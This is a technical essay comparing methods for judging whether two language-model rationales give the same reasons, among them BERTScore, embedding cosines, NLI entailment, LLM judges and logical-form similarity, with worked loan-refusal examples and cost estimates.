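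BERTScore had the highest rank correlation of the ten, at only 0.293. The correlation was 0.431 on the dataset with the simplest explanations and 0.138 on one that needed more common sense. The models are old, but the reason for the low correlation still applies. If the question is whether a girl in a picture is happy, "because she has a big smile" and "because her team just scored" can both justify the answer "yes". An explanation that gives one reason scores low if the reference gives the other.

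That low score counts against BERTScore as a measure of quality, but it is correct if the question is whether the two explanations give the same reason. The 0.293 correlation is therefore weak evidence against using BERTScore to compare rationales, and a high correlation would have been equally weak evidence for it.

Other studies of quality have also found modest correlations. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which covers explanations of why a post is hateful, BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.34 with ratings of informativeness and 0.26 with ratings of clarity. BLEURT, which is trained to predict human ratings, reached 0.50 and 0.41. According to *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a 2021 study of explanation metrics by Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie found that embedding-based metrics, especially BLEURT, correlated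 clearly better with human ratings than BLEU did. In e-ViL, however, BLEURT had a correlation of 0.248, lower than BERTScore's.

Schuff and colleagues tested whether BLEURT could replace a user study, with discouraging results. They had crowdworkers rate explanations from seven models for 100 pairs of sentences. The models' average scores differed by up to 10 points on BLEU and 0.31 on BLEURT, yet the models with the largest differences in score did not differ significantly in how often people found their explanations correct, though a real difference could have been too small for the study to detect. More importantly, the human-written explanations used as the reference for both metrics ranked in the lower half on every quality the crowdworkers rated, so similarity to them was weak evidence that an explanation was good.

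Agreement also depends on which quality the judges rate. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BERTScore was consistent with people's ratings of grammar but clearly disagreed with their ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise.

### Invented details that leave the score unchanged

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis, removed parts of the input to the best model from e-ViL. This model has one part that answers the question and another that writes the explanation. In one variant, the second part received the question and the answer as text, but nothing from the part that had processed the image. In another, it received only the answer. These are the average BERTScores, multiplied by 100, on two of the e-ViL datasets:

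| What the explanation is based on | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, question and answer | 81.56 | 86.37 |
| Question and answer | 81.19 | 86.61 |
| Answer only | 75.02 | 83.43 |

Removing the image barely changed the score. But when Ambsdorf read examples, the variant without the image was adding details that came from neither the image nor the text. For example, it described people waiting on a pavement as being in a park. Ambsdorf didn't count how often this happened, so we can't tell how large a change the scores missed.

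The last row is for a model that sees only the answer. It learns one stock explanation for each answer, such as "A man is a person" for every case of "entailment", yet it scores 75.02 on e-SNLI-VE, which has three possible answers. VQA-X has more than 3,000 possible answers, so much of the expected explanation can be guessed from the answer, and the model scores within three points of the full model. Most of each BERTScore therefore comes from what any explanation of that answer would share with the reference. The same would be true for rationales for one refusal.

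### Ratings of legal meaning

In Beauchemin and colleagues' study, law students compared a French insurance clause with GPT-4's simplified version and rated how well it kept the legal meaning. This is a stricter test than general similarity of meaning. In Quebec law, for example, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so replacing "vehicle" with "automobile", or the reverse, can change what a policy covers. Swapping "debt" for "rent" creates a similar problem.

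BERTScore had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings. The two sentence encoders did much worse, at 0.13 for sentence-t5-xxl and 0.06 for a multilingual model. BERTScore and sentence-t5-xxl were at a disadvantage because they were English versions applied to French text, but this doesn't explain the multilingual model's low correlation. The ratings were also noisy. Agreement among the students was just 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mainly because two of them were stricter than the others.

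Beauchemin and colleagues also report that BERTScore, converted to a ten-point scale, was higher than the human rating in 82.22% of cases. They point out that overrating is more dangerous than underrating because it lets bad simplifications through. But this percentage depends mostly on the scale. Raw BERTScores are high even for unrelated sentences, and subtracting a constant from all of them would lower the percentage without changing the correlation. The correlation of 0.46 is therefore the better guide to how well BERTScore separates good simplifications from bad ones.

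Their own metric, JUDGEBERT, is a French language model trained on some of the ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the rest. According to the paper, they never exceeded the human rating, which is odd because a model trained to match the ratings should err in both directions. JUDGEBERT has also been tested only on the same kind of insurance text. Still, the gap between 0.46 and 0.74 suggests that the ratings contain a pattern that BERTScore misses.

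### Two kinds of error

A score can be wrongly high for two rationales that give different reasons, as with A and F, or wrongly low for two that give the same reasons, as with A and the paraphrase P.

The first error hides disagreement between explanations, so an auditor who relies on the scores would report that a lender's model gives stable reasons when it alternates between citing debt and citing rent. In Zhou and colleagues' training method, the same error means that a new approach misses the bonus because it is worded like an old one.

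The second error creates disagreement that isn't there, and it has more causes:

- **Paraphrase.** Rewording lowers the cosine even when every step of the reasoning stays the same, as the rewritten maths solutions showed.
- **Length.** One rationale may include background or advice that the other leaves out.
- **Format.** A bulleted list and a paragraph can give the same reasons. Putting texts into a common format first can help a little, as it did with the ETH exam solutions.
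- **Language.** An encoder trained on English may place a French rationale far from its English translation. A multilingual encoder reduces this problem, and so does translating all the rationales into one language before scoring them.

Raising the threshold for "same reason" reduces the first error and increases the second. Adjusting it helps only if pairs that give the same reason generally score higher than pairs that don't. Suppose A and F score 0.95 while A and P score 0.70. Any threshold that accepts P also accepts F, so every threshold misclassifies at least one of the two pairs.

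The two errors can also cancel out in an average. If half the pairs score too high and half too low, the mean may look about right even though every individual score is wrong. Researchers who check scores against a judge should therefore report both error rates as well as the overall agreement.

### Why a high correlation can be misleading

Developers often support an encoder with its correlation with human ratings over a large and varied collection of texts. That correlation can be high even if the encoder is nearly useless for comparing rationales for one decision. Here are eight invented pairs, with a judge's rating of how far the two rationales give the same reasons:

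| Pair | What it compares | Judge's rating (0 to 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two unrelated decisions | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Two unrelated decisions | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Two unrelated decisions | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Two unrelated decisions | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | One loan refusal | 6 | 0.82 |
| 6 | One loan refusal | 7 | 0.88 |
| 7 | One loan refusal | 8 | 0.80 |
| 8 | One loan refusal | 9 | 0.86 |

The correlation between scores and ratings is 0.966 over all eight pairs, but 0.14 over the four pairs about the loan refusal. The overall correlation is high mainly because the scores differ greatly between the two halves of the table, with no overlap. Among the refusal pairs, the one with the second-highest rating has the lowest score.

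Part of this fall would happen with any imperfect measure. Statisticians call it restriction of range: when the ratings vary less, the same amount of error in the scores matters more. If the scores rise in a straight line with the ratings and scatter equally around it everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation over the whole collection and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings in the narrower group, divided by their spread in the whole collection. For an overall correlation of 0.80, about what all-mpnet-base-v2 reaches on STS data, the formula gives:

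| Spread of the ratings, relative to the whole collection | Correlation in the narrower group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |

In the invented example, u is 0.31 and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.76 for the loan refusal. The actual correlation is only 0.14 because the scores depend mostly on the topic and hardly at all on the reasons, which violates the formula's assumption. A low correlation among rationales for one decision can therefore come from the restricted range that the formula accounts for or from scores that barely reflect the reasons. Only the second is a fault of the encoder, but either makes it hard to rank the rationales.

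Beauchemin and colleagues' results contain a real case. Besides the clauses and their simplifications, they tested the metrics on a larger set that also included pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones. The correlations with the target ratings rose sharply:

| Metric | Simplified clauses only | With identical and unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| sentence-t5-xxl | 0.13 | 0.92 |
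| Multilingual encoder | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Both columns show the same three metrics. Two of them could barely rank the simplifications, but the second column alone would make all three look excellent at judging legal meaning.

BERTScore's typical error on the ten-point scale grew from 3.61 to 5.09. If the larger set has equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, and the target for unrelated pairs is 0, this implies that BERTScore gave unrelated sentences about 8 out of 10. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because it only requires unrelated pairs to score lower than the others.

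Zhou and colleagues' test avoids mixing topics by staying within one problem at a time. But sampling only the top and bottom thirds widens the range again, this time in the scores, which makes the agreement look better than it would over all pairs.

Reimers and Gurevych's dataset of arguments is closer to what is needed to check rationales. On a new topic in that dataset, the cosines reached a rank correlation of 0.51, which is much better than chance but would still leave many pairs in the wrong order.

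## Which methods compare the reasons themselves?

Researchers can compare the reasons in two rationales directly in at least four ways. They can extract the factors and compare the lists, test whether each rationale entails the other, ask a language model to judge the pair, or rewrite both rationales in logical form. With perfect models, all four would separate the paraphrase P from the factor swap F, which embedding scores often fail to do. Real models make mistakes at every step, and researchers have tested these methods less than embeddings.

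### Extracting factors, polarity and certainty

Extraction turns each rationale into a short record of what it cites. For the five loan rationales, a careful reader would write:

| Rationale | Factor | Polarity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | Debt relative to income | Affirmed | Stated outright |
| P (paraphrase) | Debt relative to income | Affirmed | Stated outright |
| N (negation) | Debt relative to income | Denied | Stated outright |
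| H (hedge) | Debt relative to income | Affirmed | Possible |
| F (factor swap) | Rent relative to income | Affirmed | Stated outright |

P gets the same record as A only if the reader treats owing a lot and repaying a lot as one factor. A reader using the CFPB's sample form would do this, because its box for excessive obligations covers both.

If X and Y are the sets of entries from two rationales, their overlap is

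|X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

This is the Jaccard index again, with reasons in place of words. The result depends on what counts as an entry:

| Compared with A | Factor only | Factor and polarity | Factor, polarity and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column ignores hedges and the last one counts them, but both come from the same records. Records can also include the rank of each factor, or whether it counts for or against the applicant. Recording whether a factor counts for or against the applicant would reveal the disagreement between models that treat never having owned a credit card as thrift and those that treat it as inexperience.

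A keyword search can't produce these records reliably. Searching for "debt" finds A, N and H but misses P. A language model can read P correctly, but it may file N under "debt, affirmed" because debt is the only factor N mentions. If each record is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both records in a pair are right about 90% of the time, and all seven in a group of seven only about 70% of the time. A sample with plenty of denials and hedges is worth checking by hand.

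Another option is to ask the explaining model for a list. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared 13 prompts that each asked for exactly three ranked features behind a decision. Twelve let the model name the features freely, and one supplied a fixed list, such as 18 fields from a client's file. The study measured "positional instability", the fraction of the three positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. With free naming, a new name for the same factor counts as a change, and a fixed list avoids this. But if the top two factors swap places, the instability is 2/3, while the Jaccard index is still 1 because the set of factors is the same. A fixed list also prevents the model from reporting any reason that isn't on it.

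The model is a poor source for that list. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for the sub-questions on which a model's repeated runs disagree and which could have changed its recommendation. They found that the factors a model names in advance have little relation to those that matter when its runs are compared. Reading a sample of the rationales would produce a better list.

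### Changed reasons or a strict threshold?

Shergadwala's study of automatic judges combined extraction with embeddings. Four language models each wrote one text for each of 80 invented employee profiles, producing 320 texts. Each model then judged every text 90 times at the setting that minimises random variation, for a total of 115,200 judgements. On average, the repeated verdicts agreed between 99.30% and 99.99% of the time, depending on the application and the type of question.

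To compare the justifications, a program first reduced each one to a short "fingerprint". For questions about length, this was the number the judge gave. For questions about particular phrases, it was the text in quotation marks. For most other questions, it was the judge's assertion without punctuation and stopwords. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedded the fingerprints, and a clustering program grouped those within a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.05. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group:

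| Question for the judge | Fingerprint | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | Number | 19% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | Assertion | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms? | Assertion | 47% |
| Does the output have exactly the required fields? | Assertion | 72% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Assertion | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | Quotation | 96% |
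| Does it use a specific phrase about areas for growth? | Quotation | 99% |

Shergadwala chose 0.05 because the encoder places "155" and "156" very close together. A looser threshold could have merged far more numbers than these two, since this kind of clustering links neighbours in a chain. If 155 joins 156 and 156 joins 157, all three end up in one group.

For word counts, the 19% mostly reflects different numbers, not different reasons. Once a program has extracted 155 and 156, it also doesn't need an embedding, because it can compare them as numbers or check whether both are below the limit of 200.

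The same threshold is much harder to justify for prose, where it requires a cosine of at least 0.95. Close paraphrases often score lower, as the polar bear headlines in Cao's test did with some encoders. The same reason in new words could therefore be put in a different group, so a stability of 35% doesn't mean that the reason changed in 65% of the runs. Shergadwala attributes the instability to the judges picking different words as evidence, such as "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. That would be a real difference in evidence, but the figures don't show how much of the instability comes from it rather than from rewording.

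The threshold alone can't explain the results, because some assertions passed it easily. In the career application, a check of the output's format reached 95%. Justifications of tone and style must therefore have varied more than those of format, in wording or substance.

The high figures could be overestimates because a quotation fingerprint drops the rest of the sentence, so "The text includes X" and "The text should have included X" become identical. The figures also depend on the number of runs. Stability for the 200-word question was 33% in sets of five runs and 19% over all 90, partly because the largest group in five runs always makes up at least 20%. The judges included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and newer models may count words better. Even so, Shergadwala's advice to use code for whatever code can check and keep language models for questions of meaning still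 holds.

### Matching factors that have different names

After extraction, a program still has to decide whether "debt burden" and "loan repayments" are the same factor. In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this with medical terms. To compare two lists, they pair each entry with at most one entry in the other list, choose the pairing with the highest total, and compute

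2 / (|X| + |Y|) × Σ P(x ≡ y)

where P(x ≡ y) is the estimated probability that two paired entries mean the same. Suppose one rationale cites debt and a short time in the job, and another cites debt and missed payments. If the probabilities are simply 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the result is 2/4 × 1 = 0.5, compared with a Jaccard index of 1/3. Studies that report "overlap" should therefore name the formula. Pairing entries one to one also prevents a vague entry such as "her finances" from matching both debt and rent.

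Wullschleger and colleagues took concepts from three standard medical vocabularies and replaced each with random synonyms. They then swapped a known share for different concepts, so they knew the true agreement. Embeddings did well when the new concepts were random, but their error rose considerably when the new concept was closely related to the old one, broader than it, or similar in spelling. Most of the other measures were not significantly affected, and Wullschleger and colleagues therefore recommend NLI or language models over embeddings. Debt and rent are closely related, and "her finances" is a broader concept, so using embeddings to compare the extracted factors would bring back the original problem.

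They also used real notes by radiologists on 109 chest X-rays, for which the radiologists had chosen standard labels too. The test was how closely each method, working from the notes alone, could estimate the agreement between the labels. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Error in the estimated kappa |
|---|---|
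| Exact match of the text | 0.38 |
| Embeddings (two models) | 0.20 and 0.21 |
| NLI (two models) | 0.09 and 0.28 |
| Language models (two models, each asked in two ways) | 0.06 to 0.34 |

The best NLI model and the best language model clearly beat the embeddings, but others did worse. Qwen3.5-9B had both the lowest and highest errors in the last row, 0.06 when it wrote out a probability and 0.34 when the researchers derived one from how likely it was to answer "yes". A reason-level method therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and the particular model and prompt need testing with control pairs.

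### Entailment in both directions

An NLI model reads two texts together and gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Two rationales have the same meaning if each entails the other. A careful reader would label the loan rationales like this:

| Compared with A | Does A entail it? | Does it entail A? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes |
| N | No, they contradict each other | No, they contradict each other |
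| H | Yes, since what is so is also possible | No |
| F | No | No |

The answers for P assume a generous reader. A strict reader would label the pair neutral, because a person can owe a lot but repay little each month. F doesn't contradict A, since a refusal can have two reasons, but a model might treat "because" as giving the only reason.

The two directions have to be combined, and studies do this differently. Suppose a perfect model gives H probabilities of 1 and 0:

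| Rule | Score of A and H |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, √(1 × 0) | 0 |
| Average, (1 + 0)/2 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1 |

Wullschleger and colleagues use the geometric mean. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses the maximum because it only checks whether an explanation is compatible with an accepted meaning. It adds NLI because explanations can share keywords but contradict each other through a negation or a reversal of cause and effect. All three rules give N and F a score of 0, so it makes sense to report the probability of contradiction separately, which would show that N conflicts with A while F only gives a different reason.

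Two-way entailment can fail when one text adds detail. If a lender adds a sentence about appeals to A, the longer text entails A but not the reverse. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured this with 1,000 pairs of correct answers, each with a short and a long answer to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin." and a sentence stating that he wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The average entailment probability over both directions was 0.291. If the long answers had reliably entailed the short ones, the average would have been at least about 0.5, so the model often failed to detect entailment in that direction too. One likely cause is that a bare name isn't a statement that anything can entail, so rationales should be full sentences before they go into an NLI model.

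NLI also works better on some models' rationales than on others'. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, used NLI to infer from a judge's rationale whether the judge preferred answer A, answer B or neither. The result matched human annotators on 83.6% of rationales when the highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, and on 60.5% otherwise. Agreement was 95% for rationales by Gemini-2.5-Pro and 54% for those by Qwen3-32B, but there were only 24 to 39 rationales per model. If one model's reasons seem to vary more than another's when compared with NLI, the cause may be that NLI is less accurate on that model's style.

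### Comparing long rationales claim by claim

Much of the training data for NLI consists of pairs of single sentences, so a long rationale is better split into claims. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for mathematical reasoning in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. The distance between two claims c and c′ is

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

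where p is the probability of entailment. A program then aligns the two lists of claims in order at the lowest total cost. A matched pair costs its distance and an unmatched claim costs 1. Dividing the total by the number of claims in the longer list gives the distance between the two texts. The average over all pairs of texts with the most common answer, subtracted from 1, is the "conditional reasoning stability". Where a claim contains a calculation, the program compares it by algebra before it uses NLI, which avoids the trouble with 155 and 156.

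With perfect NLI, comparing "debt and a short time in the job" with "debt and missed payments" costs 0 + 1, and dividing by 2 gives a distance of 0.5. But aligning the claims in order can greatly overstate the distance between two lists of reasons. Suppose one rationale cites debt and then the job, and the other cites the job and then debt. The alignment can match only one of the two factors without crossing, which leaves one unmatched claim on each side. The cost is 2 and the distance is 2/2 = 1, the maximum, although the reasons are identical. Wullschleger and colleagues' matching ignores order and would give a perfect score here, so it is better for rationales whose order doesn't matter.

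Shukla and colleagues present a framework and have not yet published results. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that splitting texts helps. They gave six models the same questions in seven languages, kept the correct answers, and compared the written reasoning using both the cosine between whole responses and a step-level score that matches sentences and steps the way BERTScore matches tokens.

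Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-response cosine, between 52% and 67% were not in the top quarter by step-level score. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect 75%, so the cosine does contain some information about the steps, but not much. Bilingual readers then rated whether the reasoning in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs was equivalent:

| Rank correlation with the readers' ratings | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
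|---|---|---|
| Step-level score | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Whole-response cosine | −0.07 | 0.03 |

These samples are small and come from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The step-level score also depends on embeddings, so A and N would probably still score as close. Replacing the sentence cosines with NLI should fix this but would take more compute.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare two rationales by answering questions about them. The single question "Do these give the same reason?" doesn't specify whether a hedge matters. Three separate questions are clearer: whether the rationales cite the same factors, whether they both affirm or both deny them (polarity), and whether they are equally certain. For P, all three answers should be yes. The only "no" should be on polarity for N, certainty for H, and factors for F.

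Judges answer some questions much better than others. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label features of written reasoning that two people had also labelled. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.84 for features such as assumptions about groups, but between 0.30 and 0.46 for two others. The researchers dropped two more labels because kappa was below 0.3.

Certainty may be the hardest of the three questions. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had a judge label how models treat a source in their reasoning, and compared its labels with a person's on 100 cases. Kappa was 0.74 for endorsing the source and 0.75 for discounting it, but 0.46 for questioning it. The person found 11 cases of questioning that the judge missed, mostly subtle caveats and mild scepticism, and the judge found 8 that the person did not. A judge might therefore identify N reliably but overlook the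 "possibly" in H.

Judges can also be too lenient. Sun and colleagues had a judge use the same three-point scale as their bilingual readers, and it never used the label "substantially different". Its ratings also matched the readers' ratings less closely than the step-level score did. A judge like this would rate almost any two rationales for the same refusal as agreeing, so its answers on pairs that differ are worth checking first.

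Checking reasoning against a specific list of points seems to help. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers and language models checked whether legal reasoning covered each issue in a case and reached the right conclusion on it. The lawyers agreed strongly with each other across 44 problems. Stronger models, including those from OpenAI and Google, also agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

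The judge can itself be biased or unstable. It may favour whichever rationale comes first, so it is safer to ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as uncertain. Shukla and colleagues also require the judge to come from a different model family than the model that wrote the texts, since related models may share mistakes. Repeating the question shows whether the judge is stable, but Shergadwala's judges gave almost perfectly stable verdicts with numbers that kept changing, so stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is right.

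### Comparing logical form

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, treat an argument as a set of premises Φ and a conclusion φ that follows from them. For a second argument with premises Ψ and conclusion ψ, the similarity is

sim = σ × s(Φ, Ψ) + (1 − σ) × s(φ, ψ)

where σ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first s is the Jaccard index of the premises, counting logically equivalent premises as the same. The second is the Jaccard index of what follows from each conclusion. For example, "The earth is round and blue" has four distinct consequences in their scheme: it is round, it is blue, it is round or blue, and it is both. "The earth is round" has one, so the two conclusions have a similarity of 1/4.

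In the loan case, the conclusion is always that the lender refused the application. With σ = 0.5, the comparison with A gives:

| Compared with A | Premises | Conclusion | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| H | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 or 0.5 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

N gets 0 for premises because it only rules out debt, so strictly speaking it isn't an argument under their definition. H has two possible values because ordinary propositional logic has no symbol for "possibly", so the hedge either disappears or becomes part of a new premise that isn't equivalent to the old one.

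All five get the full score for the conclusion, so rationales for the same verdict can't score below 1 − σ. This is another form of the shared-topic problem, but it is easier to fix because a researcher can report only the premise part. Unstated premises are harder to handle. "Her debt is high" doesn't logically imply "She was refused" without a rule that the lender refuses people with high debt. If the model adds this rule to A but not to P, their premises overlap by only 1/2.

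Heldring and Torres prove that the similarity is 1 only for logically equivalent arguments, and that it defines an embedding for every argument without losing any logical information. The proofs apply to arguments already in logical form. In practice, a language model has to find the premises, the conclusion and its consequences, and an entailment model has to decide which statements are equivalent, so the method is subject to errors in both extraction and NLI.

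They tested it by classifying 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, with 30% held back for the test. With five kinds of classifier, the F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) were:

| Embedding | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logical embeddings | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| SBERT | 0.67 to 0.78 |

The method's advantage over SBERT is large, but its lead over the OpenAI embedding was only 0.012 with the best classifier, on about 340 test arguments. The method is also still unproven for deciding whether two rationales give the same reason, which is a different task from classifying arguments in a debate.

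### What the methods cost

The earnings-call study makes the costs concrete. It has 25,298 groups of seven justifications, one group for each transcript and measure:

| Method | Runs for n rationales | Runs for the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | n, with an encoder | 177,086 |
| Extraction | n, with a language model | 177,086 |
| Language model as judge | n(n−1)/2 | 531,258 |
| Two-way NLI on whole texts | n(n−1), with an NLI model | 1,062,516 |
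| Logical form | 3n with a language model, plus NLI between premises and between consequences | 531,258, plus NLI |

A run with a small encoder or NLI model takes far less compute than one with a large language model, so equal run counts in different rows don't mean equal compute. Asking a judge in both orders doubles the number of judge runs, and splitting rationales into claims multiplies the NLI runs. Comparing two rationales of five claims each in both directions takes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 NLI runs instead of 2.

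Extraction with a fixed list of factors is the only reason-level method here that doesn't use a model to compare pairs. For 100 rationales, it takes 100 model calls, while judging every pair takes 4,950, so extraction is the natural first choice for large groups.

A judge can also score a whole group of explanations at once. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored how far five answers to a question fell into groups with the same meaning. Its score matched the experts' agreed score for 66 of 100 lists of answers and was within one point for 91. Scoring whole groups would reduce the earnings-call study to 25,298 calls to the judge, but one score for seven justifications doesn't show which of them disagree.

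### Screening with embeddings first

Because embeddings are so cheap, a researcher could use them to sort the pairs and then apply a reason-level check to those that score high. The five loan rationales make ten pairs. Here are their cosines under the same idealised arithmetic as before:

| Pair | Cosine | Same factor and polarity? |
|---|---|---|
| A and N | 0.96 | No |
| A and H | 0.96 | Yes |
| N and H | 0.93 | No |
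| A and F | 0.92 | No |
| N and F | 0.89 | No |
| H and F | 0.89 | No |
| A and P | 0 | Yes |
| H and P | 0 | Yes |
| N and P | 0 | No |
| F and P | 0 | No |

Comparing the reasons in the six high-scoring pairs would reveal the five disagreements that the cosines hide. But this check would miss A and P, and H and P, which agree despite their low scores. A researcher who counted every low-scoring pair as a disagreement would misclassify both. Real encoders score P's pairs somewhat higher, so the gap is smaller in practice, though some of the low-similarity pairs in the maths test by Zhou and colleagues also shared an approach.

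The opposite design, which checks only the outliers, would miss N, H and F. Sun and colleagues have some evidence on how well outliers show where to look. In about 2% of the pairs of responses that gave the same answer, that answer was wrong. The quarter of pairs with the lowest whole-response cosine contained 28.9% of these shared errors, barely more than the 25% expected from a random quarter. The quarter with the lowest step-level score contained 44.0%. Shared errors are not the same as different reasons, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the link between low scores and shared errors to harder questions. Still, whole-response cosine was clearly a poor way to choose which pairs to read.

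Grouping rationales by their embeddings and then checking one from each group would fail in the loan case. N, H and F would all join A's group, so the researcher would judge all four by whichever one they picked. A negation-aware encoder would help with N but not necessarily with F.

When rationales explain the same decision, nearly every pair may score high, so screening by embedding similarity would save little work. It is more useful to extract the factors from every rationale first, then use code to compare the resulting records and send only the doubtful pairs to a judge. Embeddings can still help by flagging a rationale unlike all the others, since it may cite a factor that isn't yet on the list of factors.

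Any design that skips some pairs should include a random sample of them in the reason-level check. If a researcher checks 50 skipped pairs from different cases and finds no mistakes, the true mistake rate among all skipped pairs is probably below about 6% (3 divided by 50). This assumes that the check is accurate. If the extractor labels "The lender disregarded her debt" as a debt refusal, checking more pairs with the same extractor won't reveal the error, so a person should read at least part of the sample.
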